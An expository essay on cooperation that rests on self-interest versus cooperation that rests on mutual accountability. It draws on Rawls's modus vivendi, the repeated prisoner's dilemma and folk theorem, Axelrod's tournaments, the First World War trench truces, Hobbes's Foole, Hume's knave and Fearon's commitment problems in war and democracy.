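# Cooperation from self-interest and cooperation from mutual accountability

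## The two kinds of cooperation

Two parties cooperate when each helps the other, or refrains from harming the other, and both end up better off than they would alone. In a *modus vivendi*, the partners keep to the terms only because doing so serves each of them best, given the present balance of power and interests. Partners in a relation of *mutual accountability* also accept that breaking the terms would wrong the other, and that each may demand compliance from the other and an answer for any breach. Political philosophers, moral philosophers and game theorists have all worked on the difference, mostly in separate literatures.

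The two kinds of cooperation are hard to tell apart from behavior alone when keeping an agreement is also in each person's interest. Suppose a baker buys flour from two millers, Ada and Tom, who have each agreed to deliver ten sacks every Monday at a fixed price. Both have delivered every Monday for six years. Ada delivers because the baker is a steady customer and she would lose future orders if she missed a delivery. Tom likes the orders too, but he also thinks he owes the baker the flour because he agreed to supply it, and that the baker would have every right to be angry if it did not come.

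Then the harvest fails, and flour sells in the next town at three times the agreed price. The baker is about to retire, so neither miller has future orders to lose, and hardly anyone would hear of a missed delivery. Ada has lost her reason to deliver, so she sells in the next town. If the baker complains, she may be sorry for him without seeing what the complaint has to do with her. Tom still has a reason to deliver that doesn't depend on the price. He may act on it, or he may give in to the higher price. But if he gives in, he will accept that the baker has a grievance against him in particular, and that he owes the baker an explanation and probably some money.

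So Tom's sense of what he owes does not guarantee that he will deliver the flour, and Ada may well be more punctual than he is for as long as her interest lasts. There are also other motives for cooperating. A neighbour might supply the baker because she is fond of him and wants his shop to do well. This is *care*, wanting another's good for its own sake, and she can feel it without thinking that the baker is entitled to demand anything of her.

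Two more terms help distinguish the cases. A *sanction* is any loss that someone imposes on a party that breaks the terms, whether or not it expresses blame. If the baker had cancelled Ada's later orders, he would have sanctioned her, and she could have taken the loss into account without accepting that he had any authority over her. Accountability requires that acceptance, which is why P. F. Strawson's work on resentment and Stephen Darwall's on the authority to make demands matter so much to the subject. *Reliance* is acting on the expectation that another will do something. The baker relies on both millers when he lights the oven on Monday morning, but he relies on the oven in the same way, so reliance alone does not require anyone to be answerable.

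### The treaty and the truce

The best-known statement of the contrast comes from political philosophy. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asked how a constitutional democracy could last when its citizens disagree, and will continue to disagree, about religion and what makes a life good. Some critics thought such citizens could have nothing better than a modus vivendi, which Rawls explained using the example of a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. A prudent state makes sure that the treaty is an equilibrium point, meaning that neither state gains by violating it and both know this. Each state then keeps the treaty because doing so is in its national interest, which for Rawls includes a reputation for honouring treaties. But both remain ready to pursue their goals at the other's expense, and may do so if conditions change.

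Rawls's other example is the truce between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Members of both faiths held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy. They could tolerate one another while neither side was strong enough to win. Rawls considers this toleration a mere modus vivendi, because if either faith had become dominant, its members would have stopped following the principle of toleration. They would not have had to break a promise or change a belief to do so, since they had intended to repress heresy all along and had only lacked the power.

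Against these cases he set what he called an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with opposed views of life support the same political principles, each for moral reasons of their own. His model has three groups of citizens:

- Religious believers whose account of faith itself leads to toleration and to the basic liberties.
- Adherents of a general liberal philosophy, such as Kant's or John Stuart Mill's.
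- Citizens who start from no wider doctrine and think that the political values are normally weighty enough by themselves.

Rawls compared the shared principles to theorems that people can reach from different premises. He distinguished this consensus from a modus vivendi in three ways. Citizens agree on a moral conception, a view of what justice requires, whereas a bargain would settle only who gets what. They affirm it on moral grounds. And they would keep supporting it if their own group grew to dominate the society. Rawls thought a modus vivendi was unstable because it lacks this last feature.

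Rawls later named the condition he sought *stability for the right reasons*, meaning stability that comes from the parties' moral allegiance to the terms rather than from a balance of forces. According to *Rawls, overlapping consensus, and stability for the right reasons* (2026), a chapter in an Oxford handbook on his work, citizens achieve it when each develops a sense of justice informed by some liberal conception of justice and fits that conception into a broader outlook. Their conceptions can differ as long as they belong to the same liberal family. The chapter ends with the still open question of whether this kind of stability is as important as Rawls thought.

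Moral allegiance to the terms is close to mutual accountability but differs from it. A citizen could support toleration on moral grounds, and keep to it even after power shifts to her side, while thinking that her conduct is a matter between herself and God. She would not yet accept that the people she tolerates may call her to account. Rawls moved some way towards accountability when he said that a shared conception of justice should let citizens "examine before one another" whether their institutions are just. Still, his contrast is about why people support the terms, whereas mutual accountability also concerns who may demand what of whom.

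The phrase *modus vivendi*, Latin for a way of living, comes from diplomacy, where its meaning differs from the one philosophers give it. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* describes it as an instrument recording a temporary or provisional agreement between states, which they intend to replace with something more permanent and detailed. States usually make one informally, and it never needs ratification, but it binds them under international law. Britain and France had such an arrangement in 1890 about catching and preparing lobsters in Newfoundland, and they were still renewing it, by an exchange of letters, in 1892. Philosophers kept the idea that the arrangement is provisional but dropped its legal meaning. Rawls uses the phrase to describe the parties' attitude, so even a binding treaty can be a mere modus vivendi if each side keeps it only while doing so serves its interests.

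### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its most famous model, the prisoner's dilemma, isolates the temptation that Ada and Tom faced. In the story behind the name, police question two suspects separately, and each must either stay silent or confess. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. In the general model, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice.

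In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* the four possible payoffs to a player carry names: the *temptation* for defecting alone, the *reward* for mutual cooperation, the *punishment* for mutual defection, and the *sucker* payoff for cooperating alone. With the customary numbers of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the game looks like this:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
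| **Player cooperates** | 3 for each | 0 for the player, 5 for the partner |
| **Player defects** | 5 for the player, 0 for the partner | 1 for each |

If a player's partner cooperates, the player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives the higher payoff in both cases, so a player who cares only about these payoffs defects without having to guess what the partner will do. If the partner reasons the same way, both get 1, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

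In a single round, only the order of the payoffs matters, so payoffs of 100, 3, 1 and 0 would lead to the same choices. Their sizes matter when the same two players meet repeatedly and add up their payoffs. Modellers then usually require the reward to exceed the average of the temptation and the sucker payoff. Here that average is 2.5, so two players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than two who cooperate every time.

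An *equilibrium*, in John Nash's standard sense, is a combination of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 3 to 5 by defecting. Neither are the two cells in the table where only one player defects, because the exploited player could move from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, since a player who switched to cooperation alone would drop from 1 to 0. Players can therefore be stuck in an equilibrium that they both dislike.

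If the terms of Rawls's treaty are an equilibrium point, the two states cannot be playing a single prisoner's dilemma with nothing before or after it. Something must keep each state from gaining by violating the treaty, perhaps future dealings, a reputation worth protecting or a penalty. For instance, if an outside power takes 3 points from anyone who defects on a cooperating partner, the lone defector gets 2 points instead of 5. That is less than the 3 points each player gets from mutual cooperation, so neither gains by defecting alone, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

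Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player facing a defector gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Each player would now cooperate if sure that the other would, but both may be unsure. This is the *assurance problem*, and a penalty of this size does not solve it.

Now drop the outside power, and suppose instead that each player would hate to wrong a partner who has kept faith, and hates it about as much as losing 3 points. The arithmetic comes out exactly as before. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and so is mutual defection. It follows that people with moral commitments can be in equilibrium just as selfish people can, and that an observer who knows only that neither party gains by defecting cannot tell which sort of people they are. (Whether one can write a scruple down as a cost of 3 without losing what is distinctive about it is a matter of dispute.)

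### Motive, stability and entitlement

Much of the confusion about cooperation comes from treating three questions as one: why the parties keep the terms, how much disturbance the arrangement can survive, and what the injured party is entitled to after a breach.

Self-interest is wider than greed. It includes concern for safety and reputation, and it can be long-term. Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for basing cooperation on it in seventeenth-century England, which was divided between religious sects and between Crown, aristocracy and middle classes. He appealed to the fear of death and the desire for a comfortable life. On Rawls's reading, Hobbes did not deny that people have other motives, but thought that only these gave everyone in so divided a country common ground for political argument. One can therefore design an arrangement that would work among self-interested people while expecting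 many participants to have better motives. A person can also have mixed motives, as Tom does, and partners' motives can differ. Someone like Tom may deal with someone like Ada for years, mistakenly believing that she sees things as he does.

Stability is a separate matter, because equilibrium means only that nobody gains by changing their behavior alone under current payoffs. An arrangement is stable if it also holds, or recovers, when something disturbs it. Two states with evenly matched armies and profitable trade might keep a treaty for a century out of interest alone, but sincere people may stop cooperating within a week if they think everyone else has stopped. They may also change their minds, and Rawls claimed stability for his overlapping consensus only as long as citizens do not revise their views.

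Rawls used stability as a test of motive: if support for the terms survives a shift in power, the parties supported them for their own sake. The test seems good but not conclusive. A state that has grown much stronger may keep an old treaty because it still profits from the trade, and so pass the test out of self-interest. Failing the test is better evidence, since a party that drops the terms as soon as it becomes dominant has shown fairly clearly that the balance of power was holding it to them. Rawls also allowed that a society can contain some groups of this kind without much harm, provided they are small and likely to stay small.

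We can't infer what a breach entitles the injured party to from either of the other answers. If the baker's agreement with Ada was a valid contract, a court could award him damages without asking why she had delivered on time for six years. States that sign a diplomatic modus vivendi likewise take on obligations, even if they sign only out of self-interest. An injured party might have two different things. One is the freedom to respond by leaving, taking business elsewhere or retaliating. Partners in a bare modus vivendi have at least this freedom. The other is a claim to performance, an explanation or repair from the party that broke the terms.

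A claim can exist even if the person who owes it doesn't acknowledge it, but mutual accountability requires both sides to acknowledge each other's claims. If Ada and Tom both sell in the next town and the court orders each to pay the baker the same sum, the baker has the same legal claim on both. Ada can pay as she would pay a toll. Tom would think he owed the baker something even if the case had never come to court, and he would expect the baker to answer to him if the baker had refused to pay for flour already delivered.

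## How self-interest sustains cooperation

Ada stopped delivering the baker's flour once she had no later orders to lose. Game theorists have worked out how much the future has to matter for someone like Ada to turn down a better price today. They have also found cases in which even a long future does not sustain cooperation.

### Repetition and the discount factor

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same two players meet round after round. In this example, both follow a strategy called *grim trigger*, which means that each cooperates until the other defects and then defects in every later round.

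Whether self-interest keeps both players cooperating depends on the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the next round matters relative to the present one. It can be below 1 because people care less about later gains, or because the relationship may end before those gains arrive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the mathematics is much the same in either case.

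If the discount factor is 0.5, a point in the next round is worth half a point now, a point in the round after that is worth a quarter, and so on. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, which adds up to 6. A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which also adds up to 6. The two choices are therefore equal at 0.5, and above that cooperation gives the higher total.

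For the general case, write *T* for the temptation, *R* for the reward, *P* for the punishment and δ for the discount factor. A payoff of *x* in every round from now on is worth *x*/(1 − δ) today. Against a grim-trigger partner, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

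With the standard payoffs this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If the temptation rises from 5 to 11 and nothing else changes, the threshold becomes 8/10, or 0.8. Read as a chance that the relationship continues, 0.5 means that the partners can expect two rounds on average, counting the present one, and 0.8 means five. So a partner who was reliable at the old price may not be at the new one, although her character and her view of the future are the same as before. (A changed outside option can have the same effect.)

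The figure of 0.8 also holds if the temptation is 11 in this round only, as with a failed harvest, because a defector collects it only once anyway. If the temptation stayed at 11, the players could also take turns exploiting each other, which would bring each an average of 5.5 a round, more than the 3 from steady cooperation.

A threat deters only if the other side believes it. The threat in grim trigger is believable because, once each player expects the other to defect forever, neither can do better than to defect. Game theorists call a pair of strategies *subgame perfect* if each would be a best reply to the other after any history of play, including histories that neither player expects. *Tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, generally fails this test. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other would do better to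 overlook it than to start a long exchange of alternating defections.

Tit for tat also requires more patience than grim trigger. Someone who defects on a tit-for-tat player and then returns to cooperating gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and then 3. The discount factor must be at least two-thirds to make this unprofitable. Grim trigger deters less patient partners, but it never restores cooperation after a breach.

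### The folk theorem

Even partners with a long future may not cooperate. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8 and each player must choose between grim trigger and defecting in every round. Two grim-trigger players get 15 each over the whole game, and two constant defectors get 5 each. If a constant defector meets a grim-trigger player, the defector gets 9 and the grim-trigger player gets 4. Repetition has therefore turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, in which each player does best to cooperate if the other will (15 against 9) and to defect if the other won't (5 against 4).

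The game has many equilibria besides these two. According to the *folk theorem*, if players care enough about the future, they can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more, on average, than they could guarantee themselves by defecting, which is 1 a round in the game above.

A modus vivendi can last a long time even when the pattern of cooperation is quite unfair. Suppose that one player cooperates in every round, while her partner repeatedly cooperates for two rounds and exploits her in the third. She averages a payoff of 2 a round and he averages about 3.7. If either departs from the pattern, both defect forever and get 1 a round. With a discount factor of 0.9, neither gains by departing, so she puts up with being exploited every third round.

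The folk theorem does not determine which of these equilibria people will reach, how they will find it, or whether they should accept it. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game, even the strict requirement of perfect equilibrium rules out almost no observable behavior. It is therefore fairly easy to describe a cooperative relationship as self-interested after the fact, and a theorist's success in doing so is not strong evidence for that description.

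In the early 1980s, the American political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, to find out which strategies do well in practice. Every program played every other hundreds of times, and tit for tat scored highest. It won again in a second tournament with 63 entrants, all of whom knew the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to four features: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, and it is easy for a partner to understand.

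In his memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation*, Axelrod argues that his robustness tests help answer the questions that the folk theorem leaves open. They help only partly, because a strategy's score depends on which other strategies enter. When organisers ran a close copy of his tournament about twenty years later, tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty.

### A known last round

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain if each helped the other with the harvest. But once the first farmer's corn is in, he will have no reason to return the help. His neighbour knows this and does not help him, so both lose their harvests.

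The same reasoning rules out cooperation in longer relationships if both sides know when the last round will be. In round 100 of 100, neither player has future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Since they know they will both defect in round 100 whatever they do before it, they also defect in round 99. This holds for each earlier round back to round 1, so they never cooperate.

One version of the backward-reasoning argument uses a pile of dollar bills. Two players take turns removing one or two bills, and the game ends when someone takes two or the pile runs out. By this reasoning, the first player should take two bills on the first turn and leave the rest, however large the pile is. Real players rarely do this. In long prisoner's dilemmas with a fixed number of rounds, people also behave much as they do when the number is open-ended, except in the last few rounds.

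The argument depends on very strong assumptions. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. They must also stay certain despite contrary evidence, so that even after ninety rounds of mutual cooperation, each still expects the other to defect in the ninety-first. If one player thinks there is even a modest chance that the other simply plays tit for tat, both can benefit from cooperating until near the end.

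Knowing that a relationship will end eventually isn't enough to unravel cooperation either. A shopkeeper and his customer can be sure that they will make fewer than a trillion sales, since the shopkeeper can't make more than one a second or live a thousand years. Some theorists have argued that any such upper limit starts the unravelling, but the two would have to work out the exact day on which their future sales become worth too little to protect, and each would have to know that the other had worked it out as well. Cooperation is in far more danger when the shopkeeper has set a retirement date than when the two know only that he will die someday.

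### Hidden breaches and large groups

The calculations so far assume that each partner learns at once what the other has done. Suppose that Ada delivers sacks that are slightly underweight, and the baker notices only some of the time. Let *q* be the chance that he finds out, and suppose that he ends the cooperation for good if he does. By cheating she gains *T* − *R* now. If he finds out, she loses *R* − *P* in every later round, so cheating doesn't pay as long as

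*T* − *R* ≤ *q*δ(*R* − *P*)/(1 − δ).

With the standard payoffs and certain detection, the discount factor still has to be at least 0.5. If the baker catches half of all breaches, it has to be at least about 0.67, and if he catches one in ten, about 0.91. If he never catches any, no discount factor below 1 is high enough, so Ada has no self-interested reason to fill the sacks, however long the relationship lasts.

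Partners can also mistake cooperation for defection. When a tit-for-tat player does this, she retaliates, her partner retaliates in turn, and the cycle can continue for a long time. Axelrod's original tournaments did not allow for misunderstandings, and he now considers this the most important criticism of his work. He and Jianzhong Wu later reran the second tournament with errors added, and two variants of tit for tat did well. The generous variant leaves 10 percent of defections unpunished, and the contrite variant accepts retaliation for its own accidental defections.

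Axelrod concluded from a game he staged at a US–Soviet conference in 1988 that "noise calls for forgiveness, but too much forgiveness invites exploitation." An American and a Soviet security specialist played before an audience, with a one-in-six chance that any choice would be reversed. The American deliberately defected in the first round and cooperated in only three of the nine rounds. As she had expected, her opponent thought most of her defections were accidental.

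Self-interest sustains cooperation less easily in large groups, partly because each contributor gets back a smaller share of what her contribution produces. Suppose that ten people have 10 coins each and can put them into a common pot, which an organiser triples and divides equally. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 30. But each person's 10 coins add 30 to the payout, and she gets back only 3 of those, so she is 7 better off keeping her coins, whatever the others do. In a group of a hundred, she would get back only 0.3 of a coin and be 9.7 better off keeping them.

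Retaliation is also harder to aim in a group than in a pair, where I can punish a defector by defecting. If I stop contributing to a group of a hundred because one person cheated, I hurt the 98 other contributors as much as I hurt the cheat. Members can fine or shun the cheat instead, but somebody has to take the trouble to do it, and each would rather leave that to the others. Axelrod modelled this problem with players who varied in how readily they cheated and how readily they punished. A norm against cheating emerged, along with a second norm against letting cheats off. This result depends on assuming that players were as likely to punish the lenient as to punish the cheats, which is a strong assumption about self-interested people.

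### Truces between the trenches

Axelrod's most famous example comes from the Western Front of the First World War. British and German units that faced each other for long periods often did little harm as long as the other side held back too. Soldiers called this "live and let live". Axelrod took the example from a book by Tony Ashworth, who drew on letters, archives and interviews with veterans. The Christmas truce of 1914 is the best-known case, but local truces went on throughout the war without high command's approval, as Defence-in-Depth's *The significance of the Sainsbury's Christmas truce advertisement* (2014) also points out. Some let each side collect its wounded, bury its dead or bring up rations.

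The soldiers could cooperate without liking the enemy or turning against the war. Crocker (2016) argues in *The Christmas Truce* that even at Christmas they were not defying their commanders. She attributes the ceasefire to their professionalism and the conditions of static trench warfare.

Much of the detail fits a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Units answered breaches with limited retaliation. They showed how accurately they could shoot by hitting a barn, which hurt nobody. Soldiers leaving a sector taught the local rules to their replacements, so the arrangement could outlast any one soldier's stay. When headquarters demanded more activity, units shelled the same place at the same time every day so that the other side could keep clear. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare* describes this practice as ritualised aggression.

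Commanders then began ordering raids on enemy trenches. A unit could not fake a raid, because it had to produce prisoners or casualties as proof. Each side now had to attack no matter what the other had done, and Axelrod argued that this was why the truces collapsed.

*Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) re-examines Ashworth's history and finds that the model fits it less well. Retaliation was typically about three times as strong as the original breach. Breaches were common, although two tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes would never commit one. Ashworth estimated that truces held only about a quarter of the time, overwhelmingly between non-elite units, and the model doesn't explain why they arose there and not elsewhere. The soldiers also came to regard keeping the truce as a moral matter, which made truces sturdier. Axelrod acknowledged this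 and suggested that one might model it as a change in the payoffs, which would make it a different game.

Others doubt that the soldiers were in a prisoner's dilemma at all. Gelman (2008), in *Methodology as ideology*, gave a simpler explanation: restraint reduced their immediate risk, since a man who put his head up to shoot might well get shot. Gelman and Basbøll (2014) develop this point in *When do stories work?*, crediting it in part to an earlier critique by Joanne Gowa. If staying down was already best for each soldier, he did not need the prospect of future encounters to keep him from firing, and commanders had to change the soldiers' incentives to get them to fight.

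This seems right about riflemen but works less well for gunners, who fired from far behind the line and were hard to reach. Ashworth found that when infantrymen were shelled, they got their own gunners to shell the opposing infantry, so that the opposing infantry would press its gunners to stop. This was reciprocity, and it depended on both sides expecting to face each other again. But the soldiers understood this without game theory, and Northcott and Alexandrova conclude that Ashworth's history explains the truces better than the model does. Axelrod himself says that he meant the trenches to illustrate his theory and did not expect them to convince anyone, but many readers took them as compelling evidence.

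### The Foole and the sensible knave

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes thought that people without a government would live in a state of war. *Assuring Cooperation (2010)* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person can gain by defecting. Hobbes's solution is a sovereign who punishes defectors. The paper adds that people would still need assurance that enough others will obey a would-be sovereign, because otherwise they would have no reason to fear him.

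Hobbes also imagined a critic, whom he called the Foole. The Foole knows that people make agreements and that others call it unjust to break them, but he asks why he should keep one when breaking it would serve him better. Hobbes considers cases where the other party has already done their part, or where some power can enforce the agreement, because he agrees that nobody has to go first without assurance that the other will follow.

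Hobbes gives two replies. The first is that we should judge an action by what the person could foresee, so a breach that was likely to ruin him was unreasonable even if he got lucky. The second is that nobody can survive the state of war without allies. Someone who breaks his agreements, and so shows that he thinks it reasonable to do so, can join or stay in a protective alliance only if its members misjudge him, and he can't sensibly stake his life on their mistakes.

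The second reply is strong when exclusion is catastrophic and breaches are likely to be discovered. If the Foole would gain 2 by cheating and lose 1,000 by exclusion, he should keep his agreement unless the chance of discovery is below one in 500. But if he could join another group fairly easily and exclusion would cost him only 18, he should cheat whenever the chance of discovery is below one in nine. The second case is closer to ordinary life in a settled society, where a man who loses one group of partners can usually find another.

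Hume raised a harder case a century later, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His *sensible knave* agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule. He follows the rule and has a good reputation, but he cheats when he can gain a good deal without being noticed or doing society much harm. Hobbes's reply is about people known to break their agreements, whereas the knave keeps his cheating secret and would not announce that he thinks it reasonable.

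People can sometimes cheat without losing any cooperation they need, even when the breach is known. A dying man may no longer need allies, and a man leaving the country may need only new ones who don't know his reputation. Others may be too powerful or too useful to exclude. If a village has only one doctor, her neighbours may keep dealing with her after she cheats one of them. Some breaches pass for accidents, especially among people who have sensibly learned to forgive mistakes. A group may also not mind a member cheating outsiders, as long as the other members don't expect him to cheat them too.

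Inspections, heavier penalties and better records of who has cheated can shrink these gaps. But when a single breach really is safe and profitable, calculated self-interest favours it, unless one can show, as David Gauthier later tried to, that a rational person would become someone who does not calculate this way. Hume warned that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation tend to give in to one temptation too many and lose their reputations. This is a good argument against careless knaves, but Hume admitted that it would be hard to find a satisfying answer for anyone who still wanted one. He thought that honest people feel an aversion to treachery and value looking back on their own conduct with satisfaction, and that a person who lacks such feelings has lost a considerable motive to virtue.

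## What a shift in power does to cooperation

Hume's knave cheats in secret because the people he cheats could still hurt him, but a partner who has grown too strong for the others to hurt can abandon the terms openly. Rawls thought that every modus vivendi has this weakness. He wrote that an arrangement that rests only on the interests of individuals and groups is "dependent on a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies", even if a skilfully designed constitution moderates those interests. He had in mind what he called the Hobbesian strand in liberalism, whose writers hoped to make private interests serve public purposes through devices such as the balance of powers. He found it in Montesquieu, Hume, Madison and Kant, though he added that none of them thought self-interest was the only motive available.

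### When one side's alternatives improve

The threshold for the repeated prisoner's dilemma makes the charge more exact. The punishment payoff in that game, *P*, is a player's *outside option*, meaning what she gets if cooperation ends. Suppose Ada's outside option is 1 while the baker is her only customer and rises when a second bakery opens in town. With a temptation of 5 and a reward of 3, she needs a discount factor of at least (5 − 3)/(5 − *P*) to keep cooperating.

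| Ada's outside option | Discount factor she needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | none below 1 is enough |

When her outside option is worth 3, Ada does as well without the baker as with him, so she would lose nothing if he carried out his threat to stop dealing with her. If her discount factor is 0.9, she stops delivering once her outside option passes about 2.78. She is as punctual when it is 2.7 as when it is 1, so the baker cannot tell from her record how close she is to stopping.

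He could try to keep her by giving her more. Suppose her outside option has reached 3, and he gives her one extra point after every round in which she cooperates. She now gets 4 a round and he gets 2. The discount factor she needs falls back to (5 − 4)/(5 − 3), or 0.5, while his rises from 0.5 to (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or 0.75. If he is patient enough, they go on cooperating, but she gets a larger share because her outside option has improved.

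So a shift in power can end the old terms without ending cooperation. For Rawls's purposes this is still a failure, since a religious minority that gives up public worship to keep the peace has lost its toleration. But power matters here only if it changes a party's outside option. A state that doubles its army may still gain nothing by leaving a profitable trade treaty.

### Why a rising party's promises fail

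The baker may hear about the second bakery a year before it opens. Ada could promise to keep the old price, but both of them know she will want to raise it once she has another customer. If he can buy a small mill now, he may do so and stop buying from her while she still needs him, even though both would have preferred to continue at the old price.

Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) used it to explain why states may fight even when each knows the other's strength and motives. War destroys things, so some peaceful settlement is always better for both sides than fighting. But they may be unable to reach it if one of them will later have both the power and a reason to break it.

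Suppose two states share a territory that yields 1 a year, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. All future yields are then worth 10 today. A war would give the winner the whole territory for good but destroy a fifth of its value, leaving 8. The rising state has a 20 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 70 percent chance from next year on.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 8, or 6.4. If it waits, it can get at most the whole yield, 1, this year. From next year the rising state could expect 0.7 × 8, or 5.6, from a war, so it will not settle for less. That leaves at most 4.4 for the declining state, which is worth 3.96 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 4.96 to the declining state, so it attacks.

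Both would have done better by permanently dividing the territory, with 70 percent for the declining state and 30 percent for the rising one. Those shares are worth 7 and 3, whereas war gives them an expected 6.4 and 1.6. The rising state would sign such a treaty today. Next year, however, it could demand a share worth at least 5.6 instead of 3, and nobody could make it keep its word.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition. Bargaining breaks down if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus, the amount by which the whole exceeds what the two sides together could secure by force. In the example, what the rising state can secure by force grows from 1.6 to a discounted 5.04. This shift of 3.44 is larger than the surplus of 2. If the state's chance of winning had risen to only 40 percent, the shift would have been 1.28, and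 the two sides could have made a deal.

The same condition covers some cases that look different at first. When striking first is a great advantage, a state that bargains instead hands that advantage to its rival, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. A state that gives up a mountain pass may also lose the means to resist the next demand. In Powell's view, even a dispute over something indivisible is a commitment problem. The rivals could draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the damage of fighting, if they could count on the loser to accept the result.

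Rawls expected the stronger party to abandon the terms of the treaty once power had shifted. Fearon's model adds a case in which the party losing power breaks them before the shift. Fearon stresses that this party may do so even if it expects no later attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept.

Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, where leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint, but no one could have enforced the promise. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and Fearon thinks their fear of its future power made them more willing to risk war. He does not claim that this fear caused the war by itself.

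A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon reads the old European practice of "compensation" as an example of this. A state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their reason to attack. A rising partner who was sincerely committed to the terms, as Tom is, would also have less reason to break them. But sincerity would prevent the attack only if the declining party could recognise it, and Fearon's states have no such commitment, since they take whatever they can get.

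Guarding an arrangement can also cost so much that a party would rather end it, even if the balance of power holds. Powell quotes President Eisenhower's 1953 letter about deterring the Soviet Union. Eisenhower thought that if the cost continued indefinitely, it would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that his government would have to consider whether to start a war at the best moment.

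### Democracy among self-interested citizens

In *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* (2021), the political theorist Jacqueline Basu accepts Rawls's distinction between *rational* citizens, who support democracy for private advantage, and *reasonable* citizens, who support it from principles of justice. She also accepts his definition of a democratic modus vivendi as one that rests on private advantage alone. But she disagrees with him about what rational citizens are unable to do.

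She draws on models of *self-enforcing democracy* by Adam Przeworski, Barry Weingast, James Fearon and others. These theorists wanted to know why a government that loses an election hands over power when nobody outside the country will force it to. They assumed that everyone involved is self-interested.

Suppose two parties each win half of all elections. A term in office is worth 8 to a party and a term in opposition is worth 4, so each party expects an average of 6 per term. The discount factor is 0.9 per term. If a governing party that has just lost accepts defeat, it can expect 4 now and 54 from later terms, or 58 in all. If it tries to stay in office by force, success would bring 10 a term permanently, worth 100 after discounting, and failure would bring nothing. It does better to leave if its chance of success is below 58 percent.

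That chance depends mostly on what other people do, because no leader can overturn a constitution alone. If soldiers, officials and many of its own voters would refuse to go along, the party's chance might be 20 percent, so it leaves office. Weingast argued that citizens can provide this protection if they agree on what counts as a violation and react to it together. They have to defend parts of the bargain that benefit their opponents, sometimes against a party they voted for, and they give something up now to do so. They do it because opponents they abandon today won't help them when their own rights are in danger.

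Basu uses these models against three of Rawls's claims:

- He held that citizens' interest in democracy fades as they gain power. Basu replies that the comparison with a treaty misled him. States grow stronger or weaker outside the terms of a treaty, but the democratic bargain itself creates political office and says how it changes hands. Citizens who accept the bargain have already allowed for losing office sometimes and winning it at other times.
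- He held that rational citizens agree only to obey certain institutions. Basu replies that the institutions would not last unless citizens also agreed on how to behave. They have to compromise, tolerate opponents and resist abuses, which are much the same habits that Rawls credited to reasonable citizens.
- He held that self-interest cannot reliably moderate itself or take account of others. Basu borrows a distinction from the political theorist Danielle Allen between *rivalrous* self-interest, which ignores the effect on others, and *equitable* self-interest, which gives high priority to keeping a relationship going. Someone who wants her partners to stay has reason to make sure they benefit too.

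I think Basu is right on the last two points, at least about what is possible. Self-interested people can have reasons to restrain themselves and to make sacrifices for people they don't care about. She is also right that the "fortunate convergence of interests" Rawls described need not be mere luck, since citizens help create it by giving one another reasons to cooperate.

Basu's answer on stability is more limited. It is partly true by definition, because a democracy counts as self-enforcing only if all the groups that matter already have sufficient reason to comply. The models describe what such a democracy would need, which a given country may lack. They also deal best with parties alternating in office under agreed rules. If the army in the example changes sides and the losing party's chance of success rises from 20 to 70 percent, the party stays in office. Basu accepts that unforeseen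 changes can alter the payoffs in this way, but adds that citizens may still coordinate to resist.

Rawls's case, in which one faith comes to dominate another, looks more like the army changing sides than an ordinary election. Members of a faith with nine-tenths of the population may never need the other tenth to defend them, in which case fear of being abandoned in turn gives them no reason to protect it. The minority also has less interest in cooperating. A party that expects to win one election in ten would try force at a 44 percent chance of success, while a party that expects to win half would wait for a 58 percent chance.

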